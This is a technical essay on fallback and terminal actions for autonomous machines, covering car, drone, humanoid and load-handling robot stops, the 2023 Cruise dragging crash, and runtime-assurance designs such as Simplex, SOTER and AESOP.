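China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, sets an order of preference for where a car should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car that may ask a person to take over must be able to change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre. It must aim to stop at the roadside, where it does not obstruct traffic, but may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. Similar rules apply to cars that never ask a person to take over, with a "safe area" as a further option.

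*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a global technical regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The forum adopted a companion, UN Regulation 185, at the same session. Their term "mitigated risk condition" is more accurate than "minimal risk condition", because a car standing in a motorway lane has rarely reached the lowest possible risk. BSI, the British standards body, made a similar correction years earlier. The first version of its *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". The second version, published five months later, defined a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

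The UN rules distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request, from features that don't. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a clarification to the official guidance that the engineering society SAE proposed in April 2026. Under this proposal, a vehicle with either kind of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after it leaves its operational design domain.

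What counts as a safe location is mostly up to the manufacturer. The rules set out when a vehicle needs a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state looks like, according to a proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The proposal expects the vehicle to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. Its examples of end states are:

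- a stop in the lane
- a stop on the shoulder
- leaving the highway
- driving to the nearest parking spot

The range is wide because the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in session records on GlobalAutoRegs. One consequence is that bad stopping places are poorly covered. The regulation never defines an "unsafe stop location" and does not require a report when a vehicle stops in one, according to another SAE proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore meet every reporting duty while its cars regularly stopped just past a blind bend. The designer should keep a separate list of places where the vehicle must not end a manoeuvre, such as tunnels, level crossings and fire station exits.

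Some stops can also be unnecessary. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council proposed a change for when a user starts to switch the system off but is not ready to drive by the end of the transition time. The proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the system cancel the switch-off and carry on as before instead of stopping. This seems right, since nothing is wrong with the car.

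Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation differ in legal status. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected entry into force after roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a longer period for Regulation 185. It will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so in December 2026 it is still legally a draft. The global technical regulation works through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start adding some or all of it to its own rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

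### Drones

A drone in the air can stay where it is, go somewhere else or come down. Each option relies on different equipment, and none is equivalent to parking. The user guide for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lists its failsafe actions in order of increasing severity: none, warning, hold, return, land, disarm and flight termination.

| PX4 action | What the drone does | What it relies on |
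|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | Position, battery |
| Return | Flies back, usually to its take-off point, and lands | Position, a clear route, enough battery for the trip |
| Land | Comes down where it is | Some control of height, clear ground below |
| Disarm | Stops its motors at once | Nothing in the air, but clear ground below |
| Flight termination | Switches off all controllers and moves its outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute | A working release, clear ground below |

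If several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the most severe of their actions. For most failsafes, it first holds for a few seconds, five by default, so that the pilot can notice and intervene. The pause is useful if the radio link drops briefly, but a drone that is losing height does not have time to wait.

PX4 also checks whether an action is possible before starting it. If the drone has lost its position and cannot return, the software moves on to landing, then to a descent without position control, and finally to termination. This is better than a fixed response to each condition, because the condition that triggers a failsafe often removes what the failsafe needs. Loss of satellite positioning, for example, rules out both holding position and returning.

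Returning home can be riskier than it appears, because a headwind lengthens the flight. A drone with an airspeed of 12 m/s needs 250 s to fly 3 km home in still air. Against a headwind of 8 m/s, it covers only 4 m/s over the ground and needs 750 s. A drone that flew out with the wind behind it may therefore be unable to get back even with plenty of battery left. In that case, landing early in a field is better than running out of charge over a road.

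Flight termination is for cases where continued flight is worse than a crash, such as a drone flying out of control towards an airport. A 1.5 kg drone that falls 50 m reaches about 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance, and hits the ground with roughly 740 J of energy. A parachute that slows it to 5 m/s reduces this to 19 J. This makes termination a much more acceptable fallback over people, though the parachute drifts with the wind and needs some height to open.

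### Legged and humanoid robots

None of the three stop categories is safe for a humanoid without changes. Category 0 cuts the power that keeps the robot upright. Category 1 brings the joints to rest first, but the robot still collapses when the power goes off. Category 2 holds every joint in position, but a robot stopped mid-step still topples because balancing requires constant small corrections.

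The forces in such a fall are considerable. A humanoid with rigid joints falls roughly like a uniform pole that pivots at its foot. Its centre of mass drops by half its length *L*, and this energy turns into rotation:

*mgL*/2 = ½ · (*mL*²/3) · ω²

This gives ω = √(3*g*/*L*), and the top of the pole lands at √(3*gL*). For a 60 kg robot 1.7 m tall, that speed is about 7 m/s, and the fall releases about 500 J. From a lean of 5°, the fall takes roughly 1.2 s, so a person standing next to the robot has very little time to move. A robot whose joints go limp crumples instead, so its head lands more slowly, but its 60 kg still lands on whatever is underneath.

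The safe fallback for a legged robot should therefore start with a simple balance controller that finishes the step, brings both feet under the body and keeps the robot standing still. If the robot needs to power down, it should sit or kneel first. The industrial humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the first part of this sequence, a balanced standstill, behind its light curtain.

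When a robot can no longer recover its balance, the only remaining choice is how it falls. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system for this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall. A small network monitors the robot's movements and predicts when a fall has become unavoidable. Until then, the normal controller runs undisturbed. A second policy then takes over, trained in simulation to land on the sturdier parts of the body and shield the head and hands. Compared with unprotected falls, the system cut peak contact force by 68% and peak joint torque by 78%, and prevented 99% of impacts on vulnerable parts. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), from Disney's research group, describes a related method that also lets the user choose the robot's final pose.

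These results cover damage to the robot, and neither paper measured injuries to bystanders. A fall that protects the robot's head by throwing out its arms could be worse for a child standing beside it. A fall controller is a good addition, but a designer can't count it as protection for people. Keeping people at a distance can protect them more reliably. If nobody is within 2 m of a 1.7 m robot, it can fall in any direction without hitting anyone, unless it stumbles on the way down.

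ISO's robotics committee is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, but it was still a working draft in 2025. Until such a standard applies, a manufacturer has to use the hazard analysis to justify why a balanced standstill is safe enough and explain what happens when it fails.

### Robots holding hot, fragile or human loads

When a robot is holding something that could cause harm or be harmed, its terminal action needs to be supporting the load, setting it down, and then stopping, with separate conditions for each step.

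Supporting the load comes first because it is the only part of the terminal action that works immediately. Suppose an arm is holding a pot of hot soup 0.4 m above a counter when its VLA loses its camera image. Lowering the pot at 0.1 m/s takes 4 s. If someone is reaching towards it from 0.5 m away at 1.6 m/s, their hand arrives in 0.3 s. The arm should therefore freeze with its power on, which is a category 2 stop, and begin to lower the pot only when a separate sensor detects that the space below is clear. Once the pot is on the counter and the gripper has opened, the arm can switch off.

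A robot arm holding a pot needs a surface to set it down on. A simple fallback controller can't search for one, so the designer has to provide it in advance, for example a marked spot beside the stove at a known height. A force sensor in the wrist can confirm that the pot is resting on the surface, because the arm then carries less weight. If the arm can't reach such a spot, it should keep holding the pot and call someone. How long it can hold the pot depends on its power supply, so the monitored condition has to trigger while enough power remains to hold it until someone arrives.

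Fragile loads mainly limit how hard the gripper may squeeze and how fast the arm may brake. Holding the gripper's position is usually better than holding its motor force constant, because if a glass slips slightly, a gripper pushing with constant force closes further and may crack it. Constant force is better for soft fruit, because the fruit gives way and a gripper held in a fixed position slowly loses its grip.

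When a care robot is carrying a person, it must be possible to set the person down even after the robot's computer has failed. Patient hoists commonly have a manual emergency lowering control for this reason, and a care robot needs something equivalent. Its brakes should hold the person when power fails, and a carer should be able to lower the person slowly by hand. Cutting power immediately is acceptable only if the brakes can hold the full weight. The robot should also never open its grip by default, though this might be harmless for an empty industrial gripper.

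### A four-step ladder for every robot

Some designers would prefer one scheme for all robots. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* proposes a fallback ladder with four steps for any machine whose safety check has rejected every action the planner offers:

1. **Stop.** The robot carries out a braking manoeuvre that its engineers have verified in advance.
2. **Recover.** It reverses along its recent path to the last state in which it had a permitted action.
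3. **Replan.** The planner tries again with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. **Escalate.** The robot asks a person to operate it remotely and saves its recent observations.

The scheme gives each type of robot its own safety check, with its own stopping distance and no learned parts. The check rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake afterwards. It takes 14 ms and runs on the robot's own computer, so it does not depend on a network.

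The team ran 600 simulated handling tasks with each version of the system:

| Version | Succeeded | Collided | Got stuck | Needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% |
| With the safety check and ladder | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% |
| With a learned ranking of actions as well | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% |

The safety check accounts for most of the fall in collisions, but it also makes the robot get stuck more often. The ranking then reverses that increase by steering the robot towards actions that are both permitted and useful.

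According to the paper, the braking manoeuvre is "always available", because engineers have verified it for every state in which the robot may operate. This assumes that the robot's model is more cautious than reality and that space which looks free is free. The paper lists things that break this assumption, including a payload that changes the stopping distance, a transparent obstacle, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. A wet floor in the drink robot's corridor would also break it.

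A manoeuvre can also be available but wrong. The simulated tasks involve an arm at a table, the machine for which a sudden stop is least harmful. A car on a motorway can always brake, but it may end up stationary in the fast lane. A fixed-wing drone can't brake in the ordinary sense. A walking robot has to take another step before it can stand still, so its "braking manoeuvre" would have to include that step and the balance controller it relies on. The ladder can accommodate these machines only if its first step becomes "go to this machine's safe fallback", and the designer still has to work out what that fallback is.

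The robot is supposed to try the steps in order until one succeeds, so if braking always succeeds, it should never reach the other three. The reported experiments include successful recoveries, so in practice a stop must count as success only when the robot regains a permitted action. A written rule for when to leave each step would remove the ambiguity.

The second step, reversing along a recent path, needs the most scrutiny because it assumes that the path is still clear and that the robot has identified why it stopped. If it stopped because of an unexplained contact, both assumptions are doubtful, and moving again can be far worse than staying put.

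### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A driverless Cruise robotaxi made this error in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The boards of Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:30 pm, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side on Fifth Street at a red light at Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove off. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but struck her at about 30 km/h. The Nissan's driver left the scene.

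The Cruise car stopped, then moved again a moment later with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 6 m, at up to roughly 12 km/h, before its final stop. She survived with severe injuries.

The second movement was a terminal action that worked as designed but in the wrong situation. After a minor collision, the car was supposed to pull over so that it would not block traffic, and the software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet (about 30 m) to find a suitable place. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a side impact, which is how the car's collision detection had classified this one, but the woman had gone under the front of the car.

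The car stopped much sooner because of another misreading. One rear wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, far faster than the other wheels, and the car's diagnostics classified the difference as a failed wheel speed sensor. That fault halted the car and ended the dragging, but no part of the system had recognised that someone was under the car. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not identify or track her.

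In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. In its recall filing, Cruise told the US regulator that after some collisions the software made a car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of how the company had disclosed a car's movement after one such collision.

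Whether the shoulder is a better place to stop than the lane depends on why the car is stopping. The shoulder is better for a car that has lost a sensor on an open road. After a collision, though, someone may be under or against the car, where its sensors detect least well. The expected-loss rule also favours staying in the lane. If staying there carries a loss of 5 units and driving over a person a loss of 1,000, moving is better only if the chance that someone is there is below 0.5%. A car that has just hit something it can't identify has no basis for such a low estimate.

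The draft of the UN's global technical regulation includes a rule on "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States. The Alliance supports the principle but objects that the rule seems to assume such an agent, for example a police officer, will be nearby, when in many places help takes a long time to arrive. Another proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* makes an exception that lets a road safety agent drive a driverless vehicle manually when someone needs to move it before anyone can verify that its driving system still works.

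The exception is sensible, since a car may have stopped on a railway line or next to a fire. But the decision to move the car should belong to a person who can see under it, which a remote operator can do only with cameras that show that area. Until someone has looked, the terminal action after any unexplained contact should be to stop and stay stopped, with the hazard lights on and a call for help. This will occasionally block a lane after a harmless contact, such as with a plastic bag.

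### The drink robot's terminal action

The drink robot is stable without power, it moves slowly, and a corridor is an acceptable place for it to stop, so a plain stop is the right kind of fallback. The designer still has to decide how hard the robot should brake and what it should do with the cup.

The braking program can choose between its two braking rates using the distance measured by the laser scanner and the robot's speed. The table uses the robot's usual figures and assumes a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

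| Robot's speed | Gentle stop (0.8 m/s²) is enough from | Hard stop (2.0 m/s²) is enough from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 4.42 m | 2.44 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 2.31 m | 1.45 m |

If the gap is larger than the value in the middle column, or nobody is in the way, the robot brakes gently so the drink doesn't spill. If the gap is smaller, the robot brakes hard. If the gap is smaller than the value in the last column, the robot can't stop before the person reaches it unless the person also slows down, but hard braking still reduces the speed of any contact.

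The choice depends on scanner data, so when the program stops the robot because scans no longer arrive, it has to use the last scan it received. A gentle stop is enough if that scan showed 6 m of clear corridor. If it showed someone in the robot's path at a distance near the limit, the program should subtract the distance that person could have covered since the scan and look up the result in the table.

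A lid or a less full cup could be a cheap way to prevent spills in a hard stop. In a cup of radius *r*, steady braking at *a* raises the liquid at the front rim by *ra*/*g*, and sloshing can roughly double that if the braking starts suddenly. For a cup 8 cm wide, the rise is about 7 mm with gentle braking and 16 mm with hard braking, so a drink filled to 1 cm below the rim would spill only in the hard stop. With a lid or 2 cm of free space, the robot could probably brake hard every time, and the designer would no longer have to weigh the risk of a scald against that of a collision. The arm could also raise the front of the cup during braking, but that would add a precise movement to a program that is valuable because it is simple.

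Once the robot has stopped, its arm stays locked and its gripper stays closed. It holds the cup until a staff member takes it, rather than setting it down, because the corridor has no surface at a known height and a hot drink on the floor is easy to kick over. Springs should keep the gripper closed and the wheel brakes on even if the battery runs out.

The robot doesn't pull over to the wall after a terminal action, because steering there would need the VLA, whose control has just ended, or a second driving program with its own view of the corridor. When the battery is getting low but everything else works, the VLA can still park the robot at the side as a feedback action. If the robot has touched anyone or anything, it doesn't move, even to reverse, until a staff member has checked what is in front of the wheels.

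## Keeping the safe fallback within reach

A safe fallback that works as designed can still come too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground. At the average rate of that dive, an aircraft falls 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

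A machine can be breaking no safety rule even though its fallback can no longer keep it safe. At 1.2 m/s, the drink robot needs 1.38 m to stop gently. If it is 1.3 m from a parked trolley, it hasn't touched anything, but a gentle stop would end in a collision. The designer therefore has to work with the *recoverable* states, those from which the fallback can still bring the machine to a safe state.

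### The switching rule

The program that decides when to hand over usually runs at fixed intervals, and the machine keeps moving between checks. If the program hands over now, the fallback only has to work from the present state, but if the program waits until the next check, the machine could by then be in any state that the nominal policy's commands can produce in that time. The program should therefore leave the nominal policy in control only if the fallback can still reach a safe state from every state the machine could enter before the next check. Otherwise, it should hand over immediately.

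In symbols, let *R* be the set of recoverable states, Δ the time between checks, and Reach(*s*, Δ) the set of all states the machine could enter within Δ from its present state *s*, whatever the policy commands. The policy keeps control only if

Reach(*s*, Δ) ⊆ *R*

A machine that starts in *R* therefore stays there. Each passed check guarantees that the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, and a failed check triggers the handover while the current state is still recoverable.

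For the drink robot, the gap that a stop uses up is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* the response delay, *a* the braking rate and *w* the speed of the person walking towards it. The 0.4 s delay includes up to 0.1 s of waiting for the next scan. A gentle stop that begins at the moment of a scan has only the other 0.3 s of delay and uses 4.14 m. If the robot waits for one more scan, it and the person may get 0.28 m closer, so it can afford to wait only if the gap is at least 4.42 m. That is the usual figure for a gentle stop from 1.2 m/s. With two scans a second, the wait could cost 1.40 m and the limit would be 5.54 m. With one scan a second it would be 6.94 m, which is more than the 6 m at which the robot's speed limit starts.

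"Every state the machine could enter" includes any state the policy could put it in before the brakes take hold. At 0.6 m/s, a gentle stop takes 2.31 m, but only if a program outside the VLA enforces the speed limit. Without that program, a robot whose wheels can accelerate at 1 m/s² could reach 1.0 m/s before the brakes take hold, and the stop would take 3.59 m.

Stopping-distance formulas often leave out the other party's movement. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. The robot needs 0.95 m for a stationary pallet, but 2.55 m if a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The paper also subtracts the possible sensor error from the measured distance before comparing it with the required distance, which is sensible for any machine.

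### Graded responses need earlier detection

Slowing down first and stopping only if that isn't enough uses more space than stopping straight away. For example, the drink robot might slow gently from 1.2 to 0.5 m/s, detect that the person is still coming, and only then start to stop.

| Response from 1.2 m/s | Gap it uses up |
|---|---|
| Hard stop | 2.44 m |
| Gentle stop | 4.42 m |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s, then hard stop | 4.57 m |
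| Slow to 0.5 m/s, then gentle stop | 5.26 m |

Slowing down uses 3.26 m, and a gentle stop from 0.5 m/s uses another 2.00 m. The braking is the same as in a single gentle stop, so the extra 0.84 m comes entirely from the second response delay, 0.4 s in which the robot keeps moving at 0.5 m/s while the person approaches at 1.6 m/s. Even a graded response that ends in a hard stop, which causes the spill, needs more room than an immediate gentle stop.

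A graded response therefore needs earlier detection than a direct stop. With the robot's actual speed limit of 0.6 m/s, slowing and then stopping gently uses 5.30 m of the 6 m threshold, leaving 0.70 m to spare, compared with 1.58 m for a direct gentle stop. The robot and the person close the 0.70 m in 0.25 s, so the monitor can miss two scans in a row before a graded response, compared with five before a direct stop.

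If the sensors' range is too short, the designer can lower the normal speed. Where a bend limits the view to 5 m, a robot driving at 1.1 m/s can still slow and then stop gently, because the whole response takes 4.88 m. Doors are harder, since someone may step out 3 m ahead. A gentle stop from 0.8 m/s takes 2.96 m, so a robot that passes doors at that speed can avoid a collision without causing a spill. It would take 25 s instead of 17 s to travel a 20 m corridor lined with doors.

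Another option is to start the full stop at once and cancel it if the person moves aside. This needs only 4.42 m, because the robot never has to react a second time to stop. The trip is slower, though. If the path clears just as the robot reaches 0.5 m/s, the brakes stay on for another 0.4 s and the speed falls to 0.18 m/s before the robot speeds up again.

### The Simplex architecture

Most systems that apply the switching rule follow the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. It has a nominal controller, a backup controller, and a decision module that contains the monitor and the switching logic. In the drink robot, these are the VLA, the braking program and the small program that reads the laser scanner. At each check, they work as follows:

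1. The nominal controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller computes its own command or stands ready to do so.
3. The monitor reads the machine's state and works out which states it could enter before the next check.
4. The switching logic passes on the nominal command if the backup could recover from all those states. Otherwise it passes on the backup's command.
5. After a handover, the logic returns control when a set condition holds, or waits for a person to release the machine.

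Simplex is one form of runtime assurance. Other forms modify a command instead of replacing the controller, as a control barrier function does.

The main attraction of runtime assurance is that engineers have to verify only the simple parts. Nobody can prove that a VLA with billions of parameters will always drive safely, but a team can analyse a braking program a few hundred lines long. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the team doesn't have to repeat this work when the nominal controller changes, which is useful if developers retrain the VLA every month. They also warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the nominal controller. If the backup has to take over every few minutes, the machine depends on it working thousands of times a year.

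### SOTER's conditions

The basic Simplex scheme does not specify some details, such as how often each part has to run and when the policy may safely regain control. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a programming framework for robots, turns these details into conditions, and a module that meets them all is *well-formed*. The conditions refer to a safe set of states, which the machine must never leave, and a smaller "safer" set, in which the policy may take over again.

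| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The decision module runs once every interval Δ, and both controllers run at least that often | The backup starts too late |
| Both controllers command the same outputs | The braking program has the wheels, but the VLA still moves the arm |
| From any safe state, the backup keeps the machine safe indefinitely | The handover only postpones the accident |
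| From any safe state, the backup eventually brings the machine into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ | The policy never gets control back |
| From any safer state, no possible command can make the machine unsafe within 2Δ | The policy gets control back and loses it again at once |

The decision module hands control to the backup if any possible command could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ. The check covers two intervals because one may pass before the next check and another before the backup issues its first command. Desai and colleagues prove that a well-formed module never leaves the safe set. The proof treats the policy as a black box and uses only the range of commands the policy can issue. The fourth condition isn't necessary for safety, and the drink robot deliberately violates it because only a staff member may release the robot after some stops.

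The team tested the framework on a surveillance drone with three modules, for planning a path, following it and managing the battery. In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 km, backup controllers took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the backup controller in time. The software ran on an ordinary operating system, which can delay one program while it runs another, so the first condition in the table, which the proof assumes, did not hold. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. That is plausible, but they had not yet tried it.

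### Keeping a stopping plan ready

The switching rule requires the set of recoverable states, and engineers can rarely compute it in advance for a complicated machine. Instead, the machine can simulate its own fallback while it operates. Researchers call this *model predictive shielding* when it protects a learned policy, and *fail-safe motion planning* is a similar idea for road vehicles. At each step, the machine does the following:

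1. It takes the policy's proposed command and predicts the state that this would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the fallback until the machine reaches a state it can safely remain in, such as standstill.
3. If the simulated fallback breaks no safety rule, the machine carries out the command and stores the fallback plan.
4. If it does break a rule, the machine discards the command and carries out the plan it stored at the previous step.

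The machine always has a verified plan, as long as it started with one. A failed check means only that the machine couldn't find a new plan, and the old one is still good.

Suppose someone steps into the drink robot's path 4.80 m ahead and walks towards it. For simplicity, this example leaves out the speed limit. The robot scans every 0.1 s, and a gentle stop that begins at a scan uses 4.14 m.

| Gap at this scan | Gap at the next scan if the VLA continues | Gentle stop still possible then? | Who controls the robot |
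|---|---|---|---|
| 4.80 m | 4.52 m | Yes | VLA |
| 4.52 m | 4.24 m | Yes | VLA |
| 4.24 m | 3.96 m | No | Braking program |

The robot stops with 0.10 m to spare. If it had waited for the third check to show an actual shortage of space, it would have been one scan too late.

The end state of the plan depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues mention standstill for ground vehicles, circling for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. A larger set of acceptable end states shortens the simulation, because the machine reaches one of them sooner. Simulation also adapts easily to change. If the cleaners have just mopped the corridor, the software can lower the braking rate in the model without recomputing anything else. But prediction errors grow with the length of the plan, and a simulation checks the plan only at separate moments. If a drone's simulated positions are 1 m apart,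 the plan could pass through a cable between two of them. The designer has to use smaller steps or treat each obstacle as larger than it is.

### Waiting for a slow model

Some fallbacks involve a choice. A delivery drone that finds its landing site blocked could land in a car park, land in a field or carry on if the obstruction is harmless. A large language model may choose well, but it can take seconds to answer, and by then the drone may have flown past the car park.

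Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, addressed this with a system called AESOP. It has a fast detector, which flags anything unlike the drone's earlier flights, and a slow language model, which chooses a response. In normal flight, a planner repeatedly computes a route to the goal and a route to each available fallback region. All these routes share the same next movement, so at least one fallback always remains within reach after it. The fallback routes separate from one another only after the longest time the language model may take to answer.

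When the detector raises an alarm, the drone starts along this shared part while the language model chooses a response. The planner keeps the same fallbacks within reach until the model's deadline, usually by slowing the drone down. Once the model answers, the drone either follows the route to the chosen region or resumes its task. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the model answers by its deadline, the drone reaches the chosen region within the planning period. In their simulation, the deadline was 1.5 s and the planning period was 4 s.

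They compared AESOP with two other planners in 500 simulated scenarios.

| Planner | Reached the region the model chose |
|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after the danger is known | 15% |
| Keeps fallback routes ready but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

Keeping fallback routes ready added only 8 percentage points. Allowing for the delay between the alarm and the decision added another 77, since a fallback is of little use if it is out of reach by the time the decision arrives.

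The 100% does not measure how well the model chose. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The 1.5 s deadline is also a weak point, because it came from an earlier measurement of GPT-4 with a short conversational prompt. When Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning from their drone's computer, it took 18.9 s on average, long enough for the simulated drone to fly 47 m at its average speed of about 2.5 m/s. They flew the real drone with the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 3.1 s.

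Newer models run at different speeds, but a network connection can delay any of them, so the designer needs a rule for a missed deadline. Sinha and colleagues leave this for future work, but a simple rule follows from their method. Every fallback offered to the model is still within reach at the deadline, so if no answer has arrived by then, the planner can start a default one, such as landing in the field.

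Members of the same group later moved most of the slow reasoning to before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which also finds its own fallback sites, whereas AESOP needs someone to define the regions. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that match a description such as "empty flat roofs", and another model lists dangers such as high temperature or nearby people. Each query takes about 4 to 16 s, and the drone stores the results. When a monitor triggers the fallback, the drone only has to check places against the listed dangers, which takes about 0.01 s, and plan a route, which takes 1.3 s on average.

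In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned safe landings more often than a version of AESOP's fallback planning, which does not avoid places such as a burning roof. But on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the most accurate version of FORTRESS recognised only 82% of the dangerous descriptions. Its stored sites can also go out of date if people walk onto a roof after the drone has checked it. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS does not guarantee that a fallback stays within reach during its 1.3 s delay. It would make sense to combine the two, using FORTRESS to find the sites and AESOP's shared route to keep them within reach during planning.

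### What to keep in reserve

Besides distance and time, a fallback needs power, working sensors, a computer and somewhere to go, and the nominal policy may use up any of these before the handover.

The switching rule for power works like the one for distance. SOTER's battery module compares the current charge with the most the drone could need to land plus the most it could use in the next two check intervals. If landing from the drone's maximum height takes 12% of the charge and two intervals use at most 1%, the drone must start to land when its charge falls below 13%. Desai and colleagues use the maximum height even when the drone is flying low, which wastes some charge but makes the limit easy to compute. They also check the battery less often than the position, because charge changes more slowly. The drink robot's spring-loaded brakes and gripper work even with a dead battery, but the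 robot needs power to brake gently.

A machine should hand over while it still has the sensors that its fallback relies on. A car that needs a rear radar to reach the hard shoulder can still pull over after one of its two rear radars fails. If the second also fails, the car can only stop in its lane, so it should hand over after the first failure.

The fallback should have its own processor or guaranteed time on a shared one, because a program installed on the machine may still be unable to run when needed. A VLA can keep a processor fully occupied, and the 34 crashes in the SOTER simulations show that a backup that runs late can fail to prevent a crash. The fallback also has to run on the machine, even if the nominal policy does not. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reports that general-purpose models began to issue low-level robot commands directly in 2026, and that such a model may run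 in the cloud.

Free space can run out even when everything works. A car that follows a queue onto a level crossing may be stuck there when the barriers close because the traffic ahead has stopped. Its safe fallback was to wait just before the crossing until there was room on the far side. The same applies to a tunnel or a long bridge without a hard shoulder. Before entering any of these, the car should check that it could still get through after any single fault, such as the loss of one camera. If it couldn't, the last acceptable place to stop is before the entrance.

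### Failures that both controllers share

A backup controller protects against a failure of the nominal policy only if the cause of that failure doesn't also disable the backup. Suppose the drink robot's VLA does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the braking program fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If these failures are independent, both happen together about once in a million hours. If just 1% of the VLA's dangerous failures have a cause that also disables the braking program, both happen together about once in 91,000 hours, or eleven times as often. Making the braking program more reliable would then hardly help, because about 90% of the risk comes from the shared causes.

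Sensors are the most likely shared cause. SOTER assumes that the drone's estimate of its position and speed is accurate within known bounds, and the policy, the backup and the decision module all use it. In the drink robot, the braking program uses the wheel sensors to choose between its two braking rates. Suppose these sensors report 0.6 m/s when the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s, and someone steps out 3 m ahead. The program calculates that a gentle stop needs 2.31 m and brakes gently. The stop really needs 4.42 m, so the robot is still moving at about 0.6 m/s when it reaches the person. A second speed estimate, based on how fast the distance measured by the laser scanner to a wall changes, would reveal the error.

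Or describes a similar chain of events in a warehouse. An old map shows free space where a pallet now stands, so the model proposes a shortcut. The instruction is harmless, so a check on its wording passes. The motor controller also accepts the command if it relies on the same map. The system appears to have three layers of protection, but none has information about the pallet.

Monitors can share the policy's weaknesses too. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that monitors of an AI component's internal health are almost always part of that component or depend on its outputs. It also doubts that a conventional system could stand in for the AI, since a designer who had such a system would use it in the first place, and it expects most handovers to go to a person. The doubt about conventional systems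 is convincing if the backup has to do the same job as the AI, but a fallback usually has an easier one. A robot needs AI to carry a drink through an office full of people, but a simple program can stop its wheels.

Both controllers share the brakes, wheels and floor, whatever the software does. A designer can check, for each part, what happens to the policy, the monitor and the fallback if that part fails or gives a wrong but believable value. Any part whose fault would disable all three needs a duplicate, an independent check or a fallback that works without it, such as the spring-loaded brakes.

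### What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind these methods all show that the machine stays safe if certain assumptions hold. The main assumptions are that the machine's state estimate is accurate, its physical model is right, the fallback runs on time, and nothing in the surroundings moves in a way the model excludes. The drone in the SOTER study flew among fixed obstacles at known positions, with no wind. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from its model. Their remedy is to replace single values with ranges and require the fallback to work for the worst value in each range.

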